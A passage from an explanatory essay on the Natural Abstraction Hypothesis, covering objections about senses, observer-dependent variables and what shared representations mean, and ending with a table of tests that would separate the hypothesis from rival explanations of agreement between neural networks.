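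A fairer version would fill the grid with objects, such as blocks of pixels that always change colour together, and give many networks different goals. The NAH predicts that capable networks will represent the blocks whatever their goals, while a purely goal-based account predicts that they will represent them only when the blocks affect the score.

### Senses and the choice of variables

Critics can also apply the argument about senses to the variables an observer uses to describe the world. An observer with different senses might divide a system into different parts, and so find different natural latents. Wentworth's reply about local patches applies here too. A camera and a sonar receive very different signals from a chair, but both sets of signals come from one connected region of space.

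This works well for solid objects. One commenter pointed out that people who are deaf and blind can acquire the concepts that others learn through sight and hearing, in some cases by touching a speaker's face to follow speech. But all people have similar brains and can learn from each other, so their example is weaker evidence about very different systems.

Locality helps less with concepts that depend on what people want. A weed is a plant growing where someone doesn't want it, so nothing in the plant itself makes it a weed. Units of measurement are conventions. As another commenter noted, different cultures chose different units of length, so the metre isn't a natural abstraction, although distance probably is.

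Even in physics, some useful quantities depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe a system. To calculate the entropy of a gas by counting its possible states, physicists first have to decide which states to group together, and different groupings can give different answers. The gas's energy, volume and number of molecules don't depend on this choice, so the objection doesn't apply to Wentworth's own example.

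### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't establish what their representations are about. They use a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which an internal state becomes active for dogs and also for a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and be mistaken about the horse, or it might represent "dogs, or horses in poor light" and be correct both times. Correlations between the state and the inputs are consistent with both interpretations, and finding a second network that responds in the same way doesn't rule out either one.

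Landau and Keren favour theories that tie meaning to function, on which an internal state represents dogs if the system succeeds by using it to respond to dogs. Some versions require an evolutionary history, which neural networks lack, but others allow the function to come from learning. To show that a network represents dogs in this sense, researchers would have to identify the internal state, show how it contributes to success and failure, and trace how later parts of the network use it. Similarity scores can't provide this evidence, but interventions on activations can provide some of it.

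Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' calibration results as a practical example of the problem. The connection is loose, because Fodor's puzzle would remain even if none of the agreement were due to chance.

*Reality and Practice* draws on Wittgenstein's later work to give a different account of what models converge on. It treats human categories as useful compressions whose members have overlapping similarities but need not share a single essence. On this account, images and text match because people use both in the same activities, within limits set by the physical world. Models would then converge on a snapshot of human practice, which changes over time.

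This explanation is plausible for agreement between photographs and captions. It is harder to apply to agreement between two models of molecules, although human practice determined which molecules they learned about. To test it, one could compare models trained on text from before and after 2006, when astronomers changed the definition of "planet". The models should differ in how they represent that word. Under the NAH, concepts such as "tree" and "temperature" should change much less.

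### Predictions that separate the explanations

Researchers have tried parts of several of the tests below, but none of them thoroughly enough to rule out the rival.

| Rival explanation | Test | Prediction if the rival is right | Prediction of the NAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared architecture | Compare trained and untrained networks on inputs with the same meaning but no words in common | Untrained networks agree as much as trained ones | Trained networks agree much more |
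| Shared training data | Train networks on collections that people made independently | Agreement largely disappears | Agreement remains for things that appear in both collections |
| Shared objective or labels | Use the same data with different, equally detailed tasks | Networks blend properties in ways that depend on the task | Networks use the same separate properties, perhaps different subsets of them |
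| Choice of test inputs | Test on several domains chosen in advance, with properties that vary independently | Agreement appears only in some domains | Agreement appears wherever the networks perform well |
| Shared failure | Compare agreement on solved and unsolved problems, after subtracting the score of untrained networks | Agreement is highest on unsolved problems | Agreement is highest on solved problems |
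| Senses and goals | Give general-purpose systems different sensors and goals in one structured environment | Abstractions stay different as capability grows | Abstractions become more alike as capability grows |
| Human practice | Train on text from different periods, and on data without human categories | Concepts change with usage, and agreement is weak outside human data | Physical concepts stay stable, and agreement extends to non-human data |
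| A continuum of equally good abstractions | Compare individual features across many seeds and architectures | Features spread over many different blends | Features cluster around the same few properties |
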